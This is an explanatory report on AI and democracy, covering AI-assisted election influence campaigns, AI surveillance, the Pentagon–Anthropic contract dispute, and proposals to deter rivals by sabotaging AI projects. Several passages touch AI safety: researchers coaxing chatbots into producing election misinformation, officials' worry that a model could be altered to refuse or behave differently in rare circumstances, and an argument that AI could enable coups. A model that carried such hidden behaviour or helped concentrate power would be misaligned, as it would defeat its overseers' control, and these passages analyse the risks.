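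There is good evidence that the campaign was coordinated, but the public evidence about who was behind it was weaker. The documents compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere without publishing proof that Moscow had run this one. Romanian journalists then reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. Prosecutors blamed Russia in September 2025. No one has shown that AI contributed to his success or how many of his votes came from TikTok. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone. The pro-European candidate Nicușor Dan won the repeat election that May, which Georgescu was barred from entering.

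AI's role is better documented in Moldova. Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network that paid about $170 a month for pro-Russian posts on TikTok and Facebook. The organisers taught recruits to write the posts with ChatGPT. The BBC linked the network to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman under Western sanctions, and found at least 90 TikTok accounts that together had received more than 23 million views since January.

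The governing pro-European party nevertheless kept its majority, with just over 50 percent of the vote. The posts may still have reduced its share, since nobody knows what it would have won without them. Moldovan police said that around the ballots of autumn 2024, Shor's organisation had sent about $39 million to more than 130,000 people in return for their votes. If even a small share of the recipients voted as instructed, vote-buying probably mattered much more than AI-generated text.

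### The American elections of 2024 and 2026

PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* concludes that there was no flood of AI fakes in the United States in 2024, although many experts had expected such fakes to disrupt elections around the world. The Alan Turing Institute similarly found almost no evidence that AI had affected European elections that year, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. The institute counted 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. The most famous American fake, a phone message in Joe Biden's voice telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary, was the work of an American political consultant.

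Matishak's sources say that a classified American review found campaigns by Russia, China and Iran but no evidence of successful interference in the 2024 election. Russia's campaign was the largest and sought to help Trump. The review seems to be good evidence that nobody tampered with the vote count. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion, because American investigations of foreign influence have generally examined how campaigns worked and avoided judging whether they changed votes. Too many things affect how people vote for anyone to isolate the effect of one.

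Russian influence operations were active again before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes two separate networks. One of them, Matryoshka, posted AI-generated videos on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to tell people not to vote for Democrats. The posts gained up to 200,000 views within an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg found that the operators were inflating the view counts with fake engagement. They may have wanted to impress whoever pays them as much as to reach Americans.

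The other network, Storm-1516, published the video about Talarico on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University attributed the video to the network, which other investigators have linked to Russian military intelligence. Storm-1516 had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024. More than 850,000 people saw the new video on its first day, according to Brandt, before X suspended the account. Meduza cites a single post with more than 1.3 million views. Both counts come from X, where Matryoshka was buying views, so the true audience could be much smaller.

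Three independent groups reached the same conclusion, which is fairly strong evidence of Russian involvement. The account of Moscow's aims is less independent because it came from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who described a classified assessment to reporters and who both belong to the party Russia was attacking. In *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, Matishak (2026) reports that Himes said China was also targeting particular races and that Iran and North Korea were active. He and Warner added that no country was trying to hack election infrastructure or change votes.

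It is also hard to tell how much of the planning involved AI. In October, people familiar with American intelligence said adversaries had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, but it was unclear whether they were doing so for the midterms (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*).

Talarico won, as CBS News' *Talarico says his Texas Senate win sends message to Elon Musk* reported the next day. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported that such efforts did not seem to have swayed the elections in general, though experts told CNA that the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. The video did not lose Talarico the seat, but it may have lost him some votes. A month after the election, nobody had published a study that could show whether it did.

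### Small audiences and large fears

Sceptics think foreign campaigns matter far less than the attention they get suggests. Who Targets Me, a British group that monitors political advertising, argues in *Why didn’t AI 'happen’ in 2024’s elections?* that most people are hard to persuade and that foreign campaigns reach so few people that they can usually be ignored. The best evidence for this view concerns Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. In a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper, Eady and colleagues matched survey answers to what respondents had seen in their feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of those users were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. However, they studied only Twitter, and their sample of about 1,500 people may have been too small to detect a small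 effect.

Later campaigns have also struggled to spread among real users. Russia's Doppelganger operation cloned the websites of Western newspapers. According to CyberScoop, Meta called it the most persistent covert operation it had seen from Russia since 2017, but noticed little sharing by real users. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study of propaganda in Taiwan and India, found that deception was neither the main reason people used AI nor its main effect. Indian political consultants often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

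The sceptics are probably right that the typical campaign has little effect. That is less reassuring when one success in a hundred is enough, and the yacht story reached Congress from a website hardly anyone read. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) also warns against treating the quiet of 2024 as a sign of stability. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the study of Twitter in 2016 tested crude posts that could not converse with readers.

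Fear of influence operations also does damage, and some operators depend on it. Operation Overload emails its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. A debunking may bring a video more viewers than the operators could find themselves. Brandt and her colleague James Lindsay call efforts to make people doubt an election "perception hacking", which can include exaggerating how much someone has interfered with it. Foreign states can create this doubt without changing any votes, and domestic politicians can also create it on their own.

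In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested what happens when a politician caught in a real scandal falsely calls the story misinformation. The false claim raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. Convincing fakes might make such claims work against video too. In separate experiments, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that alarming messages about disinformation made Americans less satisfied with their democracy and more willing to restrict speech.

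In a televised address in the summer of 2026, President Trump said that elections had been left open to rigging and accused China of obtaining 220 million voter files. Voter files are publicly available, and documents the White House released contained nothing new about weaknesses in election systems. Representative Himes and Senator Warner feared that Trump would use an isolated piece of intelligence to reject the November results, and they asked intelligence chiefs to be available on election day to contradict false claims.

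### Closed offices in Washington

The US government cut back much of its work against foreign influence in 2025. In February, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign influence in April. In August, the Director of National Intelligence announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The FBI, CISA and State Department offices had all exchanged information about foreign operations with private companies, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

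The administration said these offices had helped to censor Americans. In 2020, CISA had sent platforms reports about ordinary Americans' posts, and people can reasonably object to a security agency doing that. But the administration's response went much further than the complaint, since it also ended work on accounts that foreigners ran from abroad.

*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened by October 2026. In 2024, the intelligence agencies sometimes issued public statements more than once a week. When a fake video in October 2024 showed someone destroying ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania, local officials exposed it within hours and federal agencies blamed Russia the next day. For the 2026 midterms, officials planned two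 more classified reports and no public warnings. Voters therefore learned of the Russian campaign from researchers and from two Democrats, whom many Republicans were probably inclined to disbelieve.

Nobody has measured whether the earlier warnings changed what voters believed. The warnings probably helped most by giving newspapers and chatbots an authoritative source to cite while a claim was still new.

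### The European Democracy Shield and the platforms

The European Commission presented its European Democracy Shield in November 2025. It proposes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where governments can share warnings, along with a network of independent fact-checkers and a protocol for responding to large influence operations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Participation in the centre is voluntary, and much of the rest coordinates existing powers. The Shield is too new for anyone to have shown that it reduces the reach of influence operations.

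The Digital Services Act can force platforms to change, but slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian election 11 days after the court annulled the result. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. The fine may prove useful, because independent researchers now do much of the work of identifying foreign networks.

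Platforms can remove fake accounts when they want to. According to a report on Operation Overload, by mid-2025 Bluesky had suspended 65 percent of the fake accounts researchers had found there, while X had taken minimal action. Removal limits an operation's audience, but operators can open new accounts cheaply.

AI companies publish reports on influence operations that use their models. In August 2024 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that wrote articles and comments about the American election. Most of the posts OpenAI found had received few or no likes, shares or comments. Ash Center's *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* counts this among the ways AI protected the election. Such reports are valuable because a provider can see an operator's instructions, which reveal the intention behind a harmless-looking post. But they cover only operations that use hosted models and that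 the provider catches.

Safeguards on hosted models are also uneven. Before the midterms, election researchers gave several leading chatbots prompts designed to produce misinformation. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa, who reported that the results included a realistic picture of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

### Labels and corrections

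By the end of 2024, sixteen American states had passed laws on AI in elections, many of which require a disclaimer on synthetic media published close to a vote. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These rules will affect candidates and advertising agencies, who can be fined, but the Russian influence operation Storm-1516 will not label its videos. An operator with an open-weight model can also remove the code that adds the mark.

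Even accurate labels may not make AI-written arguments less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment, Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI. Some participants were told that AI had written the arguments, and nearly all of them believed it, but they were persuaded as much as participants who weren't told. This fits the *Nature* study, whose participants also knew they were talking to an AI. A label can still help with a fake video, where viewers have to judge whether an event happened rather than whether an argument is good.

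There is better evidence for corrections. Porter and Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa in 2020 and found that they reduced belief in false claims, with most of the effects still detectable more than two weeks later. Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos explaining common manipulation techniques before they encountered any, which improved their ability to recognise those techniques by about 5 percent. Both methods work only on people who see them, and researchers in these studies, as in the persuasion experiments, could guarantee an audience. Adding corrections to chatbots' answers would reach people when they ask. Brandt wants AI companies to have their chatbots warn users when little information is available about a breaking story, as many search engines already do. In the Talarico case, such a warning could have reached people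 a day before the chatbots had reliable reports to draw on.

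## Surveillance, and the cost of security powers to democracy

A government can use AI for surveillance as well as for influence operations. It can find out what people say and punish them for it, including critics who have moved abroad. Democracies may add to the damage if their officials use the foreign threat to justify secret orders, wider surveillance at home or unchecked powers.

### The labour of watching people

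Police states have always been short of staff. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, couldn't listen to everyone in a country of 16 million, even with about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants.

Suppose a government intercepts the messages of a million people who each write 50 a day. At five seconds per message, reading them all would take about 69,000 hours, a full day's work for nearly 8,700 people. At an average of 30 tokens per message, a language model would have to process 1.5 billion tokens a day, which would cost $300 at an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens.

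Sorting the messages is harder than reading them. Suppose 100 of the million people are organising protests, and the model flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The police get a list of 90 organisers and about 10,000 other people. Because more than 99 percent of the people on it are not organisers, the list would be useless in a fair trial, but a government willing to question or detain 10,000 innocent people can still use it.

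China did something similar in Xinjiang before chatbots existed. According to Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges. The platform supplied the names, but the harm also required camps, guards and a policy of mass internment.

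### Repression at home and abroad

AI companies have caught several users who seemed to be working on surveillance for the Chinese state. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and write sales material for a tool that searched Western social media for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to protest. The users claimed to send their findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. The tool appeared to run on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama, so banning the accounts would not have disabled it. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user, who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had used either system.

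A case from February 2026 goes further because it involves work already done. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit internal reports on a campaign against critics abroad. The reports described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, supported by AI models running on local machines. According to the reports, operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States, forged court documents to get a critic's social media account removed, and spread a fake obituary of a dissident. OpenAI found that false rumours of that dissident's death had circulated in 2023. Officials may exaggerate in reports to their superiors, but this match suggests that at least part of the account was true. Most of these tactics do not depend on AI, which mainly lets the same staff harass more people.

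In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flagged sensitive posts, on subjects from Taiwan to rural poverty and corrupt police. A language model can often recognise a complaint phrased as a joke or a historical comparison, which a keyword filter would miss. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China was developing models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, partly to monitor opinion. These models could let censors who don't read those languages follow conversations without relying on scarce translators.

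Russia and Iran rely more on cameras. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Moscow's system used chips from Nvidia and Intel. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran had installed facial recognition at a Tehran university to identify women without headscarves, and that an official app let approved users report unveiled women in cars.

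None of these systems needs a frontier model, so restricting access to the best models or chips will do little to stop them. Remler argues that the most serious risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds and uses it. The evidence on repression supports this, since a model that sorts complaints for a city council could sort them for the secret police with few changes.

### What buyers do with exported systems

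The best evidence that surveillance AI suppresses protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, compared records of local unrest with the authorities' purchases of facial recognition. Purchases rose after unrest. Afterwards, places that had bought more had fewer protests in weather that would normally have brought people onto the streets. Because officials don't control the weather, this comparison is better evidence than counting protests before and after a purchase.

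The same economists counted 201 deals to export Chinese facial recognition and 128 to export American systems. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, particularly in years of unrest, and the purchases coincided with declines in the quality of their institutions. This doesn't prove that the purchases caused the declines, because a president planning to jail opponents may buy facial recognition and weaken the courts for the same reason.

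Ugandan police said they had used Huawei cameras to find some of the more than 800 people they arrested after protests in November 2020. Security forces also killed more than 50 people in that unrest, and they did not need AI to do so. In Ecuador, The New York Times found in 2019 that footage from a Chinese-built emergency response system also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of following political opponents.

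Buying an AI surveillance system doesn't make a country repressive. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Whether a camera network is used to catch burglars or dissidents depends largely on who can see the footage and whether a judge can stop them, so democracies have to worry about weakening those controls at home.

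### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest American dispute about such limits began over Anthropic's contract terms for Claude, which it had supplied to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans.

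According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree on 24 February. If it refused, he would either treat Claude as dangerous, designating the company a supply-chain risk and so excluding it from defence work, or treat Claude as indispensable, using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide it without the limits.

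Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, but said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Formal designations followed under two laws.

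The Pentagon argues that a supplier can't be allowed a veto over lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that the company had wanted the department to call it for permission before making exceptions to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon in court. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, one of its fellows concedes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over how the military lawfully uses them.

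That objection is reasonable. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Even someone who approves of that decision can see why a general would worry about depending on such a supplier. But the Pentagon ran Claude on its own systems, where Anthropic could not see, change or shut down the models. The government did not dispute this in California.

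### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because disputes under each law go to a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Also extract data from or otherwise manipulate information technology |
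| Company's right to respond | Not part of the law's procedure | Before exclusion, unless the need is urgent |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August 2026) | Lawful, 2 to 1 (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |

The different wording explains part of the disagreement, because an American company with an unwelcome contract term fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". The courts also read the facts differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk had grown. Lin also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

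The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) thought the government had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's speech. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only when negotiations failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion.

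Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the contract started the quarrel. Everyone agrees the government could have ended the contract, but the timeline explains less well why it went so much further. The judges were partly discussing different technical risks. Lin considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and it could not. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's worry that the company might "manipulate Claude's design", which it could do while training a later version. The department tests each new version, but tests may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. However, every supplier trains its models and could do the same, which weakens the Pentagon's case. Its lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

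The government's lawyers also narrowed the California designation in court. They said it would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. If the government had really expected sabotage, it would probably have banned that use first.

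For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and 17 former officials from both parties supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

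### What NSPM-11 provides

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay and from several suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, which they report to two White House officials.

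The memorandum forbids the agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The defence secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons, and a classified annex was due by the same date.

The ban on unlawful surveillance does not settle the question Anthropic raised. American agencies can buy phone location records from data brokers without the warrant they would usually need to get similar records from a phone company. An analyst can use these records to follow a few people, but an AI system could use them to profile everyone in a city who visited a mosque, a clinic or a protest, and each purchase might still be lawful.

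NSPM-11 also cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. Some of those uses remain illegal, but a junior official can apply an explicit list more easily than a general reference to the Constitution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from governance to adoption. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights.

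### Why officials want speed and discretion

The argument for adopting military AI quickly begins with how slowly armies change. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, notes that Chinese open models trail American ones by months, but armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. A country with slightly worse models could therefore win by adopting them sooner. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 accordingly treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. China can also direct its companies to help its military, while American officials may have to negotiate with theirs or wait for Congress.

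The case for discretion is that officials sometimes can't explain a decision without revealing a source or telling attackers about a flaw, and that they may have to act on a threat before a hearing can be held. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains vital technology.

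The facts of this dispute do not fit the argument for urgency well. Hegseth's order let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months. During that time, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. The dispute also slowed adoption, because the Pentagon had to replace a model already working on its classified networks.

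### How discretion can help an adversary

Critics argue that such measures help a rival. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told The Cipher Brief that treating American AI laboratories as security risks was a "strategic gift to Beijing". The military loses a capable supplier, and others may hesitate to bid. The harm to democracy comes from the effect on the remaining suppliers, which have watched a competitor lose business for refusing one use and may not refuse the next. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

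Refusal matters because rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces held back. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who might disobey. A few people who control the most capable systems could then take power without persuading many others. This forecast concerns much more reliable systems than the Pentagon had in early 2026, but AI already reduces the number of people needed for surveillance.

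Company policy is a weak substitute for that check. Voters don't choose the head of an AI company, and they can't remove one whose limits they consider too strict or too loose. Amodei's limits were also contract terms that a competitor could do without. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

Comparisons with authoritarian states can also go too far. Anthropic sued the US government, won in one court and stayed in business, which a Chinese company in its position could hardly have done. The more realistic danger is gradual. In 2025 the State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media for posts that seemed to support Hamas, and the immigration agency ICE ordered a $30 million system from the software company Palantir to help find and deport people. Governments can justify each of these systems by pointing to a real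 problem and later use it for something else.

### Checks on security powers

Both laws that Hegseth used already required him to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires notice to congressional committees. Hegseth sent letters to the committees, but Lin found nothing in them, or elsewhere in the record, about which milder measures the department had considered, though cancelling the contract was an obvious option. A duty to report achieves little if Congress accepts reports that omit the reasons, so a law could delay an exclusion until the committees have received them.

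Section 4713 lets an agency exclude a company before hearing its response when the need is urgent. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and heard its objections afterwards. Anthropic argues that the department skipped a step Congress required. If the exception covers a dispute that both sides had negotiated for months, it could cover almost any dispute. Congress could fix this by making urgent exclusions expire after a few weeks unless the agency holds the postponed hearing.

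Judicial review is slow. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. A later victory for Anthropic would not restore that work. The courts may be most useful for making the government explain itself. The concession about black-box models and the friendly email of 4 March became public only because Anthropic sued.

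Other decisions leave less for a court to examine. The June licence order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable was sent in a private letter to one company. Just Security asked the Commerce Department to publish guidance on the threat, what would remove it and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. Officials could do this without publishing the technique itself. They could report exceptions under NSPM-11 to the intelligence committees in Congress as well as to the White House.

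A law on surveillance would settle more than any contract could. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which passed the House in April 2024 but not the Senate, would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. It would have bound every agency and every AI supplier. Such a law would resolve the Pentagon's objection to companies setting the rules, and much of Anthropic's objection that the rules are out of date.

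## Deterrence, agreements with rivals, and resilience

Withholding chips or models mostly delays rivals, so governments also need ways to deal with those that already have a capability. They can threaten sabotage or punishment, negotiate limits, or prepare to withstand attacks.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain lasting dominance. If the rival succeeded, everyone else would be at its mercy, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and because each side expects this, neither tries to gain dominance this way. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists between the leading AI powers.

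They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
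| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

The threat of sabotage depends on a state detecting a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, because one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging app Slack would expose most AI companies. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, objected that states can see much less of a rival's AI than of its missiles. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spying alone. Inspections could help with large data centres, but they would probably miss a better training method that runs on existing chips.

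The state must also be able to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers can't protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground takes three to five times as long. But sabotage may only delay the project. Their example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

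A little arithmetic shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth V to a state, a sabotaged one costs it L, and the chance of sabotage is s. The bid is worth making unless

s > V/(V + L).

If a state values success at ten times what it would lose to sabotage, the chance of sabotage must exceed 91 percent to deter it. If the loss is ten times the gain, as it might be in a nuclear war, a 9 percent chance of retaliation is enough. Sabotage destroys only the project, so it must be much more likely than nuclear retaliation to have the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues would add the threat of attacks on other targets, which raises the potential loss, but a state may not believe that its rival would start a war over a training run.

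Both sides also need to recognise the threshold at which sabotage becomes likely. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of copies of an AI researcher design the next generation by themselves. Developers automate their research gradually, so it may not be obvious when a recursion begins. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, argued in 2025 that the threshold has to come earlier, since a state that waits for a recursion may have too little time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments can agree in advance which projects are destabilising, and use inspections to distinguish these from ordinary AI services. The threshold would then depend on an agreement, although they present deterrence as working without long treaty negotiations.

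The last condition is restraint. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence gives both sides a reason not to strike first, whereas a state that fears falling behind in AI has a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the danger by making the escalation ladder known to everyone, preferring cyberattacks to missiles, and building data centres far from cities. These measures partly conflict, because a secret attack that looks like a software bug is less likely to start a war but also sends no warning. A government that expects such attacks may also mistake a real bug for sabotage.

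Even if these problems have solutions, the proposal addresses only a small part of AI proliferation. It might restrain the United States or China from openly bidding for dominance, but it would not protect a bank in Seoul from an attacker using a publicly available model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with controls meant to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists.

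### Sanctions and indictments

Governments have much more experience with milder penalties. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. In September 2015, after reports that Washington was preparing sanctions, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the decline had started in mid-2014, before the agreement, and China was also reorganising its military hackers at the time. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. The penalties probably helped for a while, at a time when Beijing wanted a good relationship with Washington.

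North Korea has much less to lose, because it was already under heavy sanctions and its hackers rarely travel to places that would arrest them. The Justice Department charged one of its programmers in 2018 over the hacking of Sony Pictures and other attacks, but North Korean hackers went on to steal about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Sanctions work better on a company like Alibaba, which has foreign customers and investors. Their effect on such companies is the best argument for the proposed sanctions on distillation, provided that governments don't trade them away in negotiations.

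To punish an attack, a government has to link it to a computer, the computer to a person, and the person to a state. This is often possible. For example, the FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within five days. Shared attack tools like ARTEX make tracing attacks harder. Hosted models make it easier because the provider keeps logs of what its users asked.

It is also unclear whom to punish when an attacker uses a published model. The thief who stole South Korean bank customers' data used Chinese and American models, and none of the developers took part. A government could penalise developers for releasing models without working safeguards, but enforcing such a publishing rule would require different evidence from accusing them of hacking.

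### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China made one relevant promise before Trump returned to office. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's first meeting with Xi in his second term, in South Korea in October 2025, produced a trade truce but no agreement on AI.

Talks between the United States and China on AI became more serious at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Trump spoke only of "possibly working together for guardrails", and the trip ended without a formal framework or working group (Briefs, *Trump Says He And Xi Talked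 AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed*, 2026).

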